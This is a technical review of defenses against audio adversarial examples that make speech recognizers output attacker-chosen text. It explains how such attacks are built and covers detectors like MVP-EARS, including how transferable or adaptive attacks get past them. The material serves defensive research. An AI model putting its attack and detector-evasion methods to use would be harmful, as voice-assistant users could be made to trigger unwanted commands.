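# Detecting audio adversarial examples through model disagreement, uncertainty and learned classifiers

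## How targeted audio attacks work and what a detector must do

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, or recognizers, convert recorded speech into text, now mostly with neural networks. Voice assistants, dictation software and call-transcription services depend on them. An audio adversarial example is a recording that an attacker has altered with a small computed perturbation, so that people still hear the original words while a recognizer outputs different text. The unaltered recording is called the host audio. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the false text, called the target transcript, in advance. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a review of attacks on voice systems, describes the standard worry that a harmless-sounding clip could make a home assistant unlock a door or carry out a bank transaction.

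A detector checks each recording and flags those that look like attacks before anything acts on the transcript. Researchers have built detectors that use three signals: the transcripts several recognizers produce for the same audio, the uncertainty of a single recognizer, and the audio itself.

### From waveform to transcript

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. A recognizer cuts this list into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and converts each frame into features, a smaller set of numbers that keeps what matters for speech. The most common features are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To compute them, a Fourier transform first gives the strength of each frequency in the frame. A mel filter then reweights the frequencies roughly as the human ear does, a logarithm imitates how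 people perceive loudness, and a cosine transform keeps the few components that carry most of the information.

The features go into a neural network, which outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each time step. A token may be a character, a piece of a word or a phonetic unit. The probabilities at one time step are called the output distribution. DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer from Mozilla and the target of many early attacks, produces 50 output distributions per second over 28 tokens: the letters a to z, the space, and a "blank" that adds no character.

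Decoding turns the sequence of distributions into text. DeepSpeech relies on connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method for training a network when nobody has marked where each word falls in the audio. The rule is to merge repeated tokens and then delete the blanks, so that both "lloo-ckk" and "-loc-kk-" reduce to "lock". Each such string is an alignment of the word. The probability of an alignment is the product of its tokens' probabilities across the time steps, and the probability of a phrase *p* is the sum over all its alignments:

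Pr(*p* | *x*) = Σ over alignments π of *p* ( Π over time steps *i* of *y*ᵢ(πᵢ) )

Here *x* is the audio and *y*ᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to token πᵢ at step *i*. There are far too many phrases to score them all, so greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step and reduces the resulting string, while beam search follows several candidate strings at once. The transcript omits most of what the network computed. Two recordings can yield the same sentence even if one token was dominant at every step in the first and other tokens were almost as probable in the second.

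Recognizers differ in how they divide this work:

- A hybrid recognizer, such as those built with the open-source toolkit Kaldi, uses a network to estimate the probabilities of phonetic states. A hidden Markov model (an older statistical model of sequences), a pronunciation lexicon and a grammar then assemble the words.
- A CTC recognizer, such as DeepSpeech, maps each frame directly to a distribution over characters.
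- An encoder-decoder recognizer, such as Google's Lingvo, first encodes the audio and then emits tokens one at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. A time step here is one output token and no longer one slice of audio.

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the reference text. The reference for an ordinary recording is what the speaker said, but for a targeted attack it is the target transcript, so a low rate means the attack worked.

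### The attack as an optimization

Training a recognizer means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the right transcript. An attacker who can inspect the recognizer leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the audio, with the target transcript in place of the right one. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, gave this idea the form that most later work builds on:

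minimize ‖δ‖² + *c* · ℓ(*x* + δ, *t*), with the loudness of δ below a set limit

Here *x* is the host audio, δ the perturbation and *t* the target transcript. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the recognizer assigns to *t*, so it falls as *t* becomes more likely. The term ‖δ‖² penalizes large perturbations, and the constant *c* sets the weight given to producing the target relative to keeping the perturbation quiet. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) uses a more general form, a task loss plus a weighted acoustic loss, which also covers recognizers without CTC.

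Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on DeepSpeech with 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and ten wrong target sentences for each. Every attempt succeeded, meaning that the output matched the target letter for letter. The perturbation peaked on average 31 decibels below the host audio, at about 3% of its peak amplitude. They compare this with the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. Longer targets needed louder perturbations, by about 0.1 decibels per extra character. The attack also made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as chosen sentences, with a mean perturbation of −20 decibels. Making DeepSpeech output nothing was easier than making it output a particular phrase.

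Carlini and Wagner also tried a loss that stops pushing a target character's score up once it leads all its rivals at its time step. This lowered the mean perturbation to −38 decibels, but the exact target then came out reliably only under greedy decoding. An attacker who wants the quietest possible perturbation therefore has a reason to leave the target characters only narrowly ahead, and these narrow leads are visible in the output distributions. The minimal perturbations were also brittle. Faint random noise destroyed the target transcript, while the same level of noise left the transcripts of ordinary recordings intact. But Carlini and Wagner could make clips that survived such noise by optimizing for it, which made the perturbations about 10 decibels louder. A detector that relies on brittleness therefore forces attackers to use more audible perturbations, which some will accept.

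Decibels are a poor guide to what people notice. A loud tone hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard sound that nobody would hear, and a psychoacoustic attack uses it to place the perturbation where the host audio covers it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) reports such an attack on Kaldi that succeeded in up to 98% of cases. The perturbation did not make the original speech harder for listeners to understand, and none of them made out the target transcript.

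In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used masking in an attack on Lingvo. They penalized the part of the perturbation that rises above the host audio's masking threshold, instead of penalizing the perturbation's size. All 1,000 of their examples produced the target sentence exactly, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. In a listening test, people reported noise in 23% of the new examples, 19% of clean clips and 66% of clips made with the Carlini and Wagner attack. The perturbation is hard to hear but not inaudible, since listeners who heard a clean clip and its altered version side by side picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

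All these results concern audio files that go straight into the recognizer. Playing a clip through a loudspeaker adds echo and noise, and in simulated rooms the imperceptible examples never succeeded. Qin and colleagues made versions that worked in the simulated rooms about half the time, but 83% of listeners heard noise in them, compared with 6% for clean clips. Most published detectors address file-based attacks, which are easier to hide.

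### What attackers want and what they know

An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong. This is much easier than producing a chosen transcript, since a single misspelled word is enough. Carlini and Wagner dismiss such attacks as usually uninteresting because turning "sentence" into "sentense" does little for an adversary. That is fair if the adversary wants to issue commands, but less fair if they want to keep a phone call out of a searchable surveillance archive, a case that Abdullah and colleagues take seriously. Targeted and untargeted attacks also leave different traces. A targeted attack has to make the recognizer output a whole sentence that was not spoken, and most of the detectors covered here look for the side effects of doing so.

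Attacks also differ in the access they require. A white-box attacker has the recognizer's parameters and can compute gradients, which show the direction to change each audio sample to lower the loss. The attacks on DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo described above are all white-box. A black-box attacker can only submit audio and observe the output, as is usually the case with a commercial service.

Genetic attacks work without gradients. They maintain a population of slightly altered clips and breed new ones from those that score best for the target. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, used this method against a small network that recognizes single words such as "yes" and "stop". The attack changed the network's output to a chosen word in 87% of attempts, and listeners still labelled 89% of the altered clips with the original word. Full sentences proved much harder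 to attack. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) combined genetic search with gradient estimation to attack DeepSpeech. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, give a 35% success rate for this combined attack. Abdullah and colleagues doubt that it counts as black-box, because the attacker must see the recognizer's probabilities and most commercial services return only text.

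An attacker without access can also compute the example on a surrogate model that they can inspect, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the recognizer under attack.

### Three signals for a detector

In a targeted attack, a person hears one sentence but the protected recognizer outputs another. Each family of detectors checks for a different consequence of that mismatch.

Transcript comparison runs one or more auxiliary recognizers alongside the protected one. If the perturbation fools only the recognizer it was made for, the others will still output roughly what the speaker said, and the transcripts will differ. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) introduced MVP-EARS, the best-known detector of this kind. Uncertainty detectors need only the protected recognizer. They rely on the intuition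 that forcing a sentence onto unrelated speech makes the recognizer's output distributions flatter or less stable than they are for real speech. Learned classifiers are trained on clean and attacked audio to detect traces of the perturbation in the waveform or its features, without using the transcript.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 500 papers, lists three detectors for speech recognizers: a convolutional network that Samizade and colleagues trained on MFCCs, a method by Yang and colleagues that compares the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole, and MVP-EARS. It lists no detector based on uncertainty.

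A detector only accepts or rejects audio, whatever signal it uses. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) contrasts detection with two other defenses: adversarial training, which includes attacked audio in the recognizer's training data, and preprocessing, which filters or compresses the audio to try to destroy the perturbation. Detection is easy to add to an existing system because it leaves the recognizer unchanged, but it also leaves the perturbation in the audio. A correct alarm stops the false command without recovering the true one, so the user has to speak again, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to block someone's commands.

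Abdullah and colleagues set two standards for any defense. At minimum, it must stop attackers who do not know it exists. A strong defense must also stop adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. One example is a joint attack, which optimizes the audio both to produce the target transcript and to pass the detector.

### Error rates and false alarms

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each recording and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate, which Zeng and colleagues call the defense rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. The share it misses is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of benign (unattacked) recordings that it flags. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Developers can set the threshold using only benign recordings, by choosing the false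 positive rate they will tolerate, so they don't need examples of future attacks.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes a detector's performance in a single number that does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign recording. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

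Experiments often use equal numbers of attacks and benign clips. In use, attacks are rare, and this changes what an alarm means. If a fraction *q* of all inputs are attacks, and the detector has detection rate *D* and false positive rate *F*, then

share of alarms that are real = *qD* / ( *qD* + (1 − *q*)*F* )

With three auxiliary recognizers, MVP-EARS missed 0.21% of attacks and falsely flagged 0.04% of benign clips. Suppose a voice service receives 1,000,000 clips, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with these error rates would catch nearly all 100 attacks, but it would also flag about 400 of the 999,900 benign clips, so only about one alarm in five would be real. The table keeps the detection rate fixed and varies the false positive rate.

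| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.04% | about 400 | 1 in 5 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 1 in 500 |

Catching the last few attacks barely changes the share of alarms that are real, while the false positive rate changes it almost in inverse proportion. The false positive rate is also harder to measure. Zeng and colleagues tested 2,400 benign clips, so their 0.04% rate amounts to a single false alarm. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.23%, at which only one alarm in 24 or so would be real. The clips also came from the "clean" portion of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, which has less background noise than a kitchen or car.

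A high AUROC does little to prevent this problem. A detector that scores 1% of benign recordings as more suspicious than every attack, and the other 99% as less suspicious than every attack, has an AUROC of 0.99. But any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags at least that 1% of benign recordings, so in the example above about 99 alarms in 100 would be false.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If analysts investigate each one, they would have to sort through 10,000 false alarms per million inputs to find the 100 real attacks. If the device just asks the user to repeat the command, a 1% false positive rate means users needlessly repeat about one command in a hundred, which is a small nuisance compared with the recognizer's ordinary mistakes. The same rate would be hard to justify on an emergency line or in a medical device, where rejecting a recording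 can delay the response.

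## Comparing the transcripts of several recognizers: MVP-EARS

Makers of flight control software for airliners often have separate teams write several programs from one specification. The programs run side by side, and the system compares their results at set checkpoints. This is called multiversion programming and goes back to 1977. Independent teams seldom make the same mistake, so a flaw in one program usually shows up as a mismatch with the others. A break-in usually shows up the same way, because an exploit that takes over one program will probably fail on the others.

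Zeng and colleagues applied the idea to speech with MVP-EARS. All recognizers share one specification, to turn speech into text, but companies have built theirs separately, with different architectures, parameters and training data. An adversarial example corresponds to the exploit, and a mismatch between the transcripts reveals it.

The analogy is imperfect because two good recognizers often disagree about ordinary speech, over a name, a homophone or a mumbled word, whereas two correct flight control programs should always agree. Most of the design of MVP-EARS is meant to distinguish these disagreements from those an attack causes.

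### From four transcripts to one verdict

The protected recognizer in the experiments is DeepSpeech 0.1.0, which Zeng and colleagues chose because Carlini and Wagner had published an attack on it. The auxiliary recognizers are DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. All four transcribe the same recording in parallel. In one of the adversarial examples, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and the target transcript is "a sight for sore eyes":

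| Recognizer | Transcript |
|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.0 (protected) | A sight for sore eyes |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | I wish you live |
| Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe (same output) | I wish you wouldn't. |

Only the attacked version outputs the target. Its successor also gets the sentence wrong, but its mistake stays close to what the speaker said.

The system then replaces each word with a phonetic code that represents its pronunciation, so that harmless differences in spelling do not look like disagreement. In Zeng and colleagues' example, "pear" and "pair" count as identical.

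The next step compares the protected recognizer's encoded transcript with that of each auxiliary recognizer, using Jaro-Winkler similarity, a measure that statisticians developed for matching names in records. In its standard form it starts from the Jaro similarity of two strings *a* and *b*:

*J* = ⅓ ( *m*/|*a*| + *m*/|*b*| + (*m* − *t*)/*m* )

Here |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the strings, and *m* is the number of characters they share at roughly the same position (no further apart than about half the length of the longer string). The number *t* is half the count of shared characters that appear in a different order. If the strings share no characters, *J* is 0. Winkler's addition rewards strings that begin alike:

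similarity = *J* + 0.1 · *k* · (1 − *J*)

where *k* is the length of the common beginning, up to four characters. Identical strings score 1.

Unrelated English sentences score well above 0 because they share many letters and spaces. On the example's plain text, without phonetic codes, the formula gives about 0.54 for "a sight for sore eyes" against "I wish you wouldn't", and about 0.58 against "I wish you live". This is why Zeng and colleagues' thresholds look so high. With a single auxiliary recognizer, they flag a recording if its score falls below 0.88 for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, 0.82 for Google or 0.85 for Amazon. An ordinary transcription error can produce a score close to these thresholds. If nobody had attacked the recording, and DeepSpeech 0.1.0 had transcribed it correctly while version 0.1.1 still output "I wish you live", the two transcripts would score about 0.89 on plain text, just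 above the 0.88 threshold.

With one auxiliary recognizer, MVP-EARS gets a single score, and a threshold is enough to classify the recording. With three, it passes a vector of three scores to a binary classifier, which learns from labelled vectors to separate benign from adversarial recordings. Zeng and colleagues mostly used a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of points. They also tried a vote among the ten most similar training recordings and a random forest (a large set of decision trees), and neither changed the accuracy with three auxiliary recognizers by more than 0.04 percentage points. MVP-EARS doesn't compare the auxiliary recognizers with each other or take a vote on the right transcript, although in the example two of them output the speaker's exact words.

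The choice of similarity measure usually made little difference. Zeng and colleagues compared Jaro-Winkler with cosine similarity and the Jaccard index, each with and without phonetic encoding, on 960 test recordings. Nearly every combination classified more than 99% of them correctly. The exception was the Jaccard index without phonetic encoding when Google and Amazon were the auxiliary recognizers. It flagged 38 of 480 benign recordings as adversarial, and phonetic encoding removed nearly all of these false alarms. Jaro-Winkler with phonetic encoding was the most accurate, usually by only one or two recordings.

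### Results on attacks against DeepSpeech

Zeng and colleagues built what was, to their knowledge, the largest collection of audio adversarial examples at the time. It contains 1,800 white-box examples, including 990 that Carlini and Wagner supplied. Another 600 come from the attack that combines genetic search with gradient estimation, which Zeng and colleagues class as black-box. That attack could insert only two words per recording, and each example took about 90 minutes to compute, versus 18 minutes for a white-box example. All 2,400 examples fool DeepSpeech 0.1.0. The benign set for comparison consists of 2,400 LibriSpeech recordings.

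The main experiment used five-fold cross-validation: the researchers split the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. These are the averages for the support vector machine:

| Auxiliary recognizers | Accuracy | Benign recordings flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
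| Google | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google | 99.75% | 0.29% | 0.21% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Amazon | 99.86% | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| Google, Amazon | 99.82% | 0.08% | 0.29% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

DeepSpeech 0.1.1 was a better auxiliary recognizer than Google's, even though it has the same architecture as the version under attack and differs only in implementation improvements. Zeng and colleagues conclude that almost any second recognizer will do, however similar it is to the first. The result may also reflect a weakness in the attacks, which were fitted so closely to one model that a minor update defeated them. If so, the conclusion holds only as long as attacks stay that fragile.

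Using two or three auxiliary recognizers instead of one mostly reduces false alarms, because one recognizer's mistake matters less when others agree with the protected one. The differences at the bottom of the table are tiny, though. With 4,800 recordings, accuracies of 99.86% and 99.88% correspond to seven and six errors.

Zeng and colleagues had reported similar figures in their December 2018 preprint, using about half as much data (1,125 benign recordings and 1,125 adversarial ones). Accuracy with one auxiliary recognizer ranged from 98.67% to 99.78%. With three auxiliary recognizers, two of the classifiers made no errors on 450 test recordings, but they made a handful in the larger experiment.

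A detector that learns from examples of one attack may miss others, so Zeng and colleagues also tested attacks that the detector had not seen. For the systems with one auxiliary recognizer, they set the thresholds given above (0.82 to 0.88) from benign recordings alone, allowing a false positive rate of up to 5%. The detectors then caught 99.83% to 100% of all 2,400 adversarial examples, while flagging 3.92% to 4.75% of the benign recordings. That is a high false positive rate to accept in order to catch the last few attacks. If one recording in 10,000 is an attack, only about one alarm in 400 or 500 would be real.

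For systems with several auxiliary recognizers, Zeng and colleagues trained the classifier on one kind of attack and tested it on the other. Classifiers trained on white-box examples detected 99.17% to 99.33% of black-box ones, and those trained on black-box examples detected 99.89% to 100% of white-box ones. These rates are high, but the test is easier than it sounds because the classifier receives only similarity scores, not the audio. Any attack that fools DeepSpeech 0.1.0 alone produces the same low scores, whatever method the attacker used. Neither set contained an attack that also fools a second recognizer, which would have tested the classifier on a new pattern of scores.

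Running a second recognizer added little delay. DeepSpeech 0.1.0 took 8.8 seconds per recording on average, and running version 0.1.1 alongside it added 0.065 seconds, or 0.74%. The similarity score and the classifier took a few millionths of a second. These figures measure waiting time, not computing work. The second recognizer still needs its own memory and processor time for every recording, including the vast majority that nobody has tampered with. Amazon Transcribe, a cloud service, was slow to return results, and Zeng and colleagues suggest running several good recognizers locally instead.

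### When the transcripts mislead

The method needs auxiliary recognizers that are accurate on ordinary speech. When Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi, which made too many mistakes on benign recordings, detection accuracy fell below 80%, on a test where guessing would give 50%. A poor auxiliary recognizer disagrees with the protected one whether or not there is an attack, so a low similarity score is only weak evidence of an attack.

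Accurate recognizers can also transcribe the same words in different formats. In the preprint, Zeng and colleagues trace one false alarm to a recording that DeepSpeech transcribed as "SEVENTEEN SEVENTEEN" and Google as "1717". DeepSpeech spells out every number because its alphabet has no digits. A developer could fix this by converting numbers, abbreviations, dates and currency signs to one format in all transcripts before comparing them.

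Zeng and colleagues also tested whether MVP-EARS detects untargeted attacks, which they created by adding noise to 118 recordings from Common Voice. The noise had about four times the power of the speech. People could still make out the words, but the recognizers' word error rates rose above 80%. With thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, the detectors flagged more than 90% of these recordings. Zeng and colleagues consider this a success, though a weaker one than on targeted attacks, and attribute the difference to the relatively small word error rates of the noisy recordings.

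These recordings were altered only by noise, not by a computed perturbation, and someone speaking next to a loud machine could produce much the same audio without any bad intent. For that person, the 90% is a false positive rate. The noise level was extreme, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly false alarms rise at milder levels. The main experiment doesn't show this either, because its benign recordings all come from clean audiobook readings. Many of the adversarial examples started from Common Voice clips, which volunteers record on their own equipment, but Zeng and colleagues give no false positive rate for unaltered clips of that kind.

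An attack can also escape detection by causing too little disagreement. Zeng and colleagues concede that their method will probably fail if the host audio resembles the command. An auxiliary recognizer would then output the speaker's words and the protected one the attacker's, but the two transcripts would still score as similar because the measure compares spelling or sound, not meaning. On plain text, "lock the front door" and "unlock the front door" have a Jaro-Winkler similarity of about 0.97, far above every threshold that Zeng and colleagues used. Raising the threshold above 0.97 would not help much, because it would also flag benign audio with everyday recognition errors.

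They argue that the detector still takes away much of the attacker's freedom. Earlier attacks could hide any command in any recording, including music, but an attacker facing MVP-EARS has to start from speech that sounds like the command. This makes it hard to hide an order to unlock a door in a pop song. The restriction matters less to an attacker who can choose or record the host audio, although a listener would then hear a sentence suspiciously close to the command.

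### Attacks that fool more than one recognizer

If an attack fools both the protected recognizer and an auxiliary one, both output the target transcript and their similarity score is high. Zeng and colleagues therefore tried to produce such attacks. They started with CommanderSong, which hides commands in songs and works on Kaldi. Its creators had described a way to extend it to DeepSpeech by attacking Kaldi first, then using the result as the host audio for an attack on DeepSpeech with the same command. When Zeng and colleagues did this, the final recordings fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi.

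They then tried the two-step approach on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and 0.1.1, which are far more similar than DeepSpeech and Kaldi. None of the resulting recordings fooled both versions. In a third test, they changed one setting of the Kaldi model, and CommanderSong's recordings no longer fooled it.

These failures are weak evidence that no better attack was possible, although they made comparing transcripts look safe in 2019. In each two-step attempt, the second attack was optimized only against the second recognizer, so nothing in it preserved the first attack's effect. Neither attempt optimized one recording against both recognizers at once. Zeng and colleagues expected transferable attacks to appear and tried to prepare the detector for them.

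No such attacks existed to train on, so the researchers made up the scores they would produce. They needed no audio because the classifier receives only three scores per recording. For example, an attack that fools DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and Google but not the other two would make DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and Google agree on the attacker's command, just as they agree on a benign sentence. The researchers therefore drew Google's score at random from those of the benign recordings, and the scores for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Amazon from those of the real adversarial examples. They made 2,400 score vectors for each of six hypothetical attacks, three that fool one auxiliary recognizer and three that fool two.

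When the classifier was trained and tested on one hypothetical attack at a time, it was 98.12% to 99.25% accurate on attacks that fooled one auxiliary recognizer and 96.46% to 98.52% accurate on attacks that fooled two. The false positive rate rose to between 1.50% and 5.34%, from 0.04% for the system trained on real examples, because the hypothetical attacks leave fewer low scores. A real adversarial example from the collection typically has three, so the classifier can accept a benign recording that has one low score because a recognizer mistranscribed it. An attack that fools two auxiliary recognizers leaves only one low score, so a classifier that detects it must also flag many of these benign recordings.

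The classifier did much worse when tested on a different kind of hypothetical attack from the one it was trained on. The table gives the share of attacks it caught. The rows show which auxiliary recognizers the training attacks fooled, and the columns show which ones the test attacks fooled. All of the attacks also fool the protected recognizer.

| Fooled in training | Test: DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Google | Test: DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Amazon | Test: Google and Amazon |
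|---|---|---|---|
| None (real examples) | 36.79% | 30.33% | 65.17% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 89.12% | 75.75% | 63.33% |
| Google | 68.13% | 16.04% | 82.58% |
| Amazon | 20.75% | 58.50% | 86.21% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Google | – | 76.17% | 74.38% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Amazon | 23.13% | – | 72.12% |
| Google and Amazon | 10.08% | 16.04% | – |

The lowest figure, 10.08%, reflects the training attacks for that row, in which Google and Amazon always agree with the protected recognizer and only the score for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 is low. The classifier therefore learns to rely on that score and ignore the other two. The test attack fools DeepSpeech 0.1.1, so the only recognizer that disagrees is Amazon, whose score the classifier ignores.

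The first row shows the detector that scored 99.88% in the main experiment. It would still catch 99.83% of hypothetical attacks that fool one auxiliary recognizer, because the other two scores are still low. It would miss a third to two thirds or more of attacks that fool two, depending on which two.

To fix this, Zeng and colleagues trained a combined system on all three hypothetical attacks that fool two auxiliary recognizers. It classified 97.22% of the test vectors correctly, missing 2.08% of the attacks and flagging 3.47% of the benign vectors. It also caught every real adversarial example and every hypothetical attack that fools just one auxiliary recognizer. The drawback is again false alarms. With one attack per 10,000 recordings, about one alarm in 350 would be real, down from one in five.

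Their claim that this training puts the defender "one giant step ahead" of attackers is too generous, because the test vectors came from the same pools of scores as the training vectors. The experiment shows only that the classifier can separate scores that the researchers had arranged to be separable. In the invented attacks, each auxiliary recognizer also either agrees with the command as well as it would with a benign sentence or is not fooled at all. A real attack that partly transfers might make an auxiliary recognizer output some of the target words and some of the speaker's, with a score in between.

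Training cannot help the detector against an attack that fools every recognizer in the system. All the transcripts then contain the attacker's command, all the scores are high, and the detector receives the same vector as when a person really speaks the command. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the protection lasts only as long as no attack can fool all the recognizers. They thought such an attack would be "difficult, if not impossible" in the foreseeable future, given how complex and varied recognizers are.

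Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) were less confident. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, they point out that adversarial examples can transfer to other models, so comparing recognizers is "not guaranteed to be successful". In 2020 this was an objection in principle, since most evidence for transfer came from image classifiers. But it motivated their own detector, which measures the uncertainty of a single recognizer and so doesn't depend on a second one resisting the attack.

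Four years later, *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) supported this objection with data. It tested MVP-EARS on commercial services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, using recordings made to transfer between recognizers. All ten commands succeeded on all four services, whether the detector compared two, three or four recognizers. A command counted as a success if at least one recording of it got through, so the test does not show what share of recordings MVP-EARS would catch. But an attacker who can try several recordings needs only one to work, and the detector offered no protection against such an attacker in this test.

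### Later detectors

MVP-EARS has had few direct successors, and Li and colleagues list no other detector of its kind. Part of the reason may be the memory and time needed to run several recognizers at once. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) call this impractical in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, and add that transcripts of different lengths are hard to combine. MVP-EARS avoids the second problem because it only measures how similar the transcripts are and doesn't merge them into one.

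Pizarro and colleagues' own detector also compares transcripts, but it uses only one recognizer. It runs that recognizer three times at different numerical precisions, rounding the numbers inside the network to one 32-bit format and two 16-bit formats. An attack computed at one precision often works less well at another. The suspicion score is the average word error rate between each pair of transcripts. The detector fits a normal distribution to the scores of benign recordings and flags any recording whose score is too far from it, so it needs no adversarial examples for training.

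MVP-EARS was tested on four types of recognizer, using 100 examples of the Carlini and Wagner attack and 100 of a psychoacoustic attack for each model. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.95 on a CTC recognizer built on wav2vec 2.0, a network with self-supervised pretraining (learning to predict hidden parts of unlabeled audio), and 0.91 to 0.98 on an older encoder-decoder design. It was lower on OpenAI's Whisper, at 0.77 to 0.86, and on another Transformer recognizer, at 0.75 to 0.78. DistriBlock, which uses the output distributions of a single recognizer, reached at least 0.94 on every model in the same test.

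MVP-EARS compares different recognizers, whereas this design compares three runs of the same network. The runs make the same everyday mistakes, so they disagree very little on benign recordings, and the problem that made Kaldi unsuitable as an auxiliary recognizer does not arise. For one of the wav2vec 2.0 models, the average word error rate between runs was about 0.2%. But the runs also share most of the network's vulnerabilities. When Pizarro and colleagues attacked that model at 32-bit precision and ran it in the coarser of the two 16-bit formats, 83 of 100 transcripts no longer matched the target exactly. The word error rate against the target was only about 26%, so most of the attacker's words remained. In the MVP-EARS example, by contrast, the Google and Amazon transcripts contained none of the attacker's words.

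For the Transformer recognizer trained at 32-bit precision, switching to the finer 16-bit format stopped only 7 of 100 psychoacoustic examples from producing the exact target transcript. The detector's AUROC on psychoacoustic examples for that model was 0.64. An attack that targeted all three precisions at once reduced detection to chance.

The detector takes only about 0.08 seconds per recording and needs only the transcripts, so a developer can use it when they can choose the network's precision but cannot read its probabilities. It is a poor substitute for a second recognizer if the aim is to check one system against another that was built independently.

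*Muting Whisper* (2024) describes an attack in which a 0.64-second sound stops Whisper from transcribing any speech that follows it. The paper suggests transcribing each recording with several diverse models as a possible future defense, but does not test this. Comparing transcripts should work well against this attack, since an empty transcript and a full sentence have the lowest possible similarity. However, the paper also reports that a single sound can silence more than one Whisper model if the attacker computes it for several of them together. A second Whisper model could therefore fail along with the first, so a defender would need an auxiliary recognizer from outside the Whisper family.

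## Why targeted attacks seldom transferred between older recognizers

Comparing transcripts exposes an attack only if the attack works on some recognizers and fails on others. If both the protected and the auxiliary recognizer output the target transcript, the example passes as ordinary speech. The auxiliary recognizer does not have to transcribe the audio correctly. Even if the perturbation garbles its transcript, the detector can still catch the attack as long as that transcript does not match the attacker's target.

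The important figure for a defender is therefore the rate of targeted transfer, the share of examples made for one recognizer that also make another output the target transcript. A detector with one auxiliary recognizer will miss roughly that share of attacks, or more.

Attackers also rely on targeted transfer when they use a surrogate model to attack a commercial recognizer. If the attack succeeds, the recording fools both recognizers, so it is more likely than an ordinary white-box example to fool the auxiliary recognizer as well.

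Most experiments between 2018 and 2022 found that targeted attacks almost never transferred between recognizers, which helps explain why detectors like MVP-EARS did so well at the time. These experiments tested recognizers trained from scratch on transcribed speech, such as DeepSpeech and the hybrid systems built with Kaldi, and their results do not carry over to recognizers with self-supervised pretraining.

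### Transfer between copies of DeepSpeech

The largest of these experiments is in the appendix to the review by Abdullah and colleagues. They trained nine copies of Mozilla's DeepSpeech 0.4.1 on LibriSpeech, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting values. The researchers then picked 98 test recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on them with 11 target sentences, including "open the door" and "transfer money to my account".

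The attack produced 17,243 examples, and none of them made another copy output the target transcript. The target did not appear among the other copies' ten most probable transcripts either. The researchers then trained nine more copies that also shared the seed, and again no example transferred. They attribute this to graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so two training runs with identical settings still produce different networks.

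Two later papers describe this experiment differently. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) says that the models differed only in their seed, while *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) says that they shared even the seed. Each describes only part of the experiment, which tested both cases and found a transfer rate of zero in both. The appendix is inconsistent about how many models each case included. Its main text describes two sets of nine copies, while the captions mention eight copies with different seeds and one with the same seed. Both later papers also call the models DeepSpeech2, a different design from the Mozilla version cited in the appendix.

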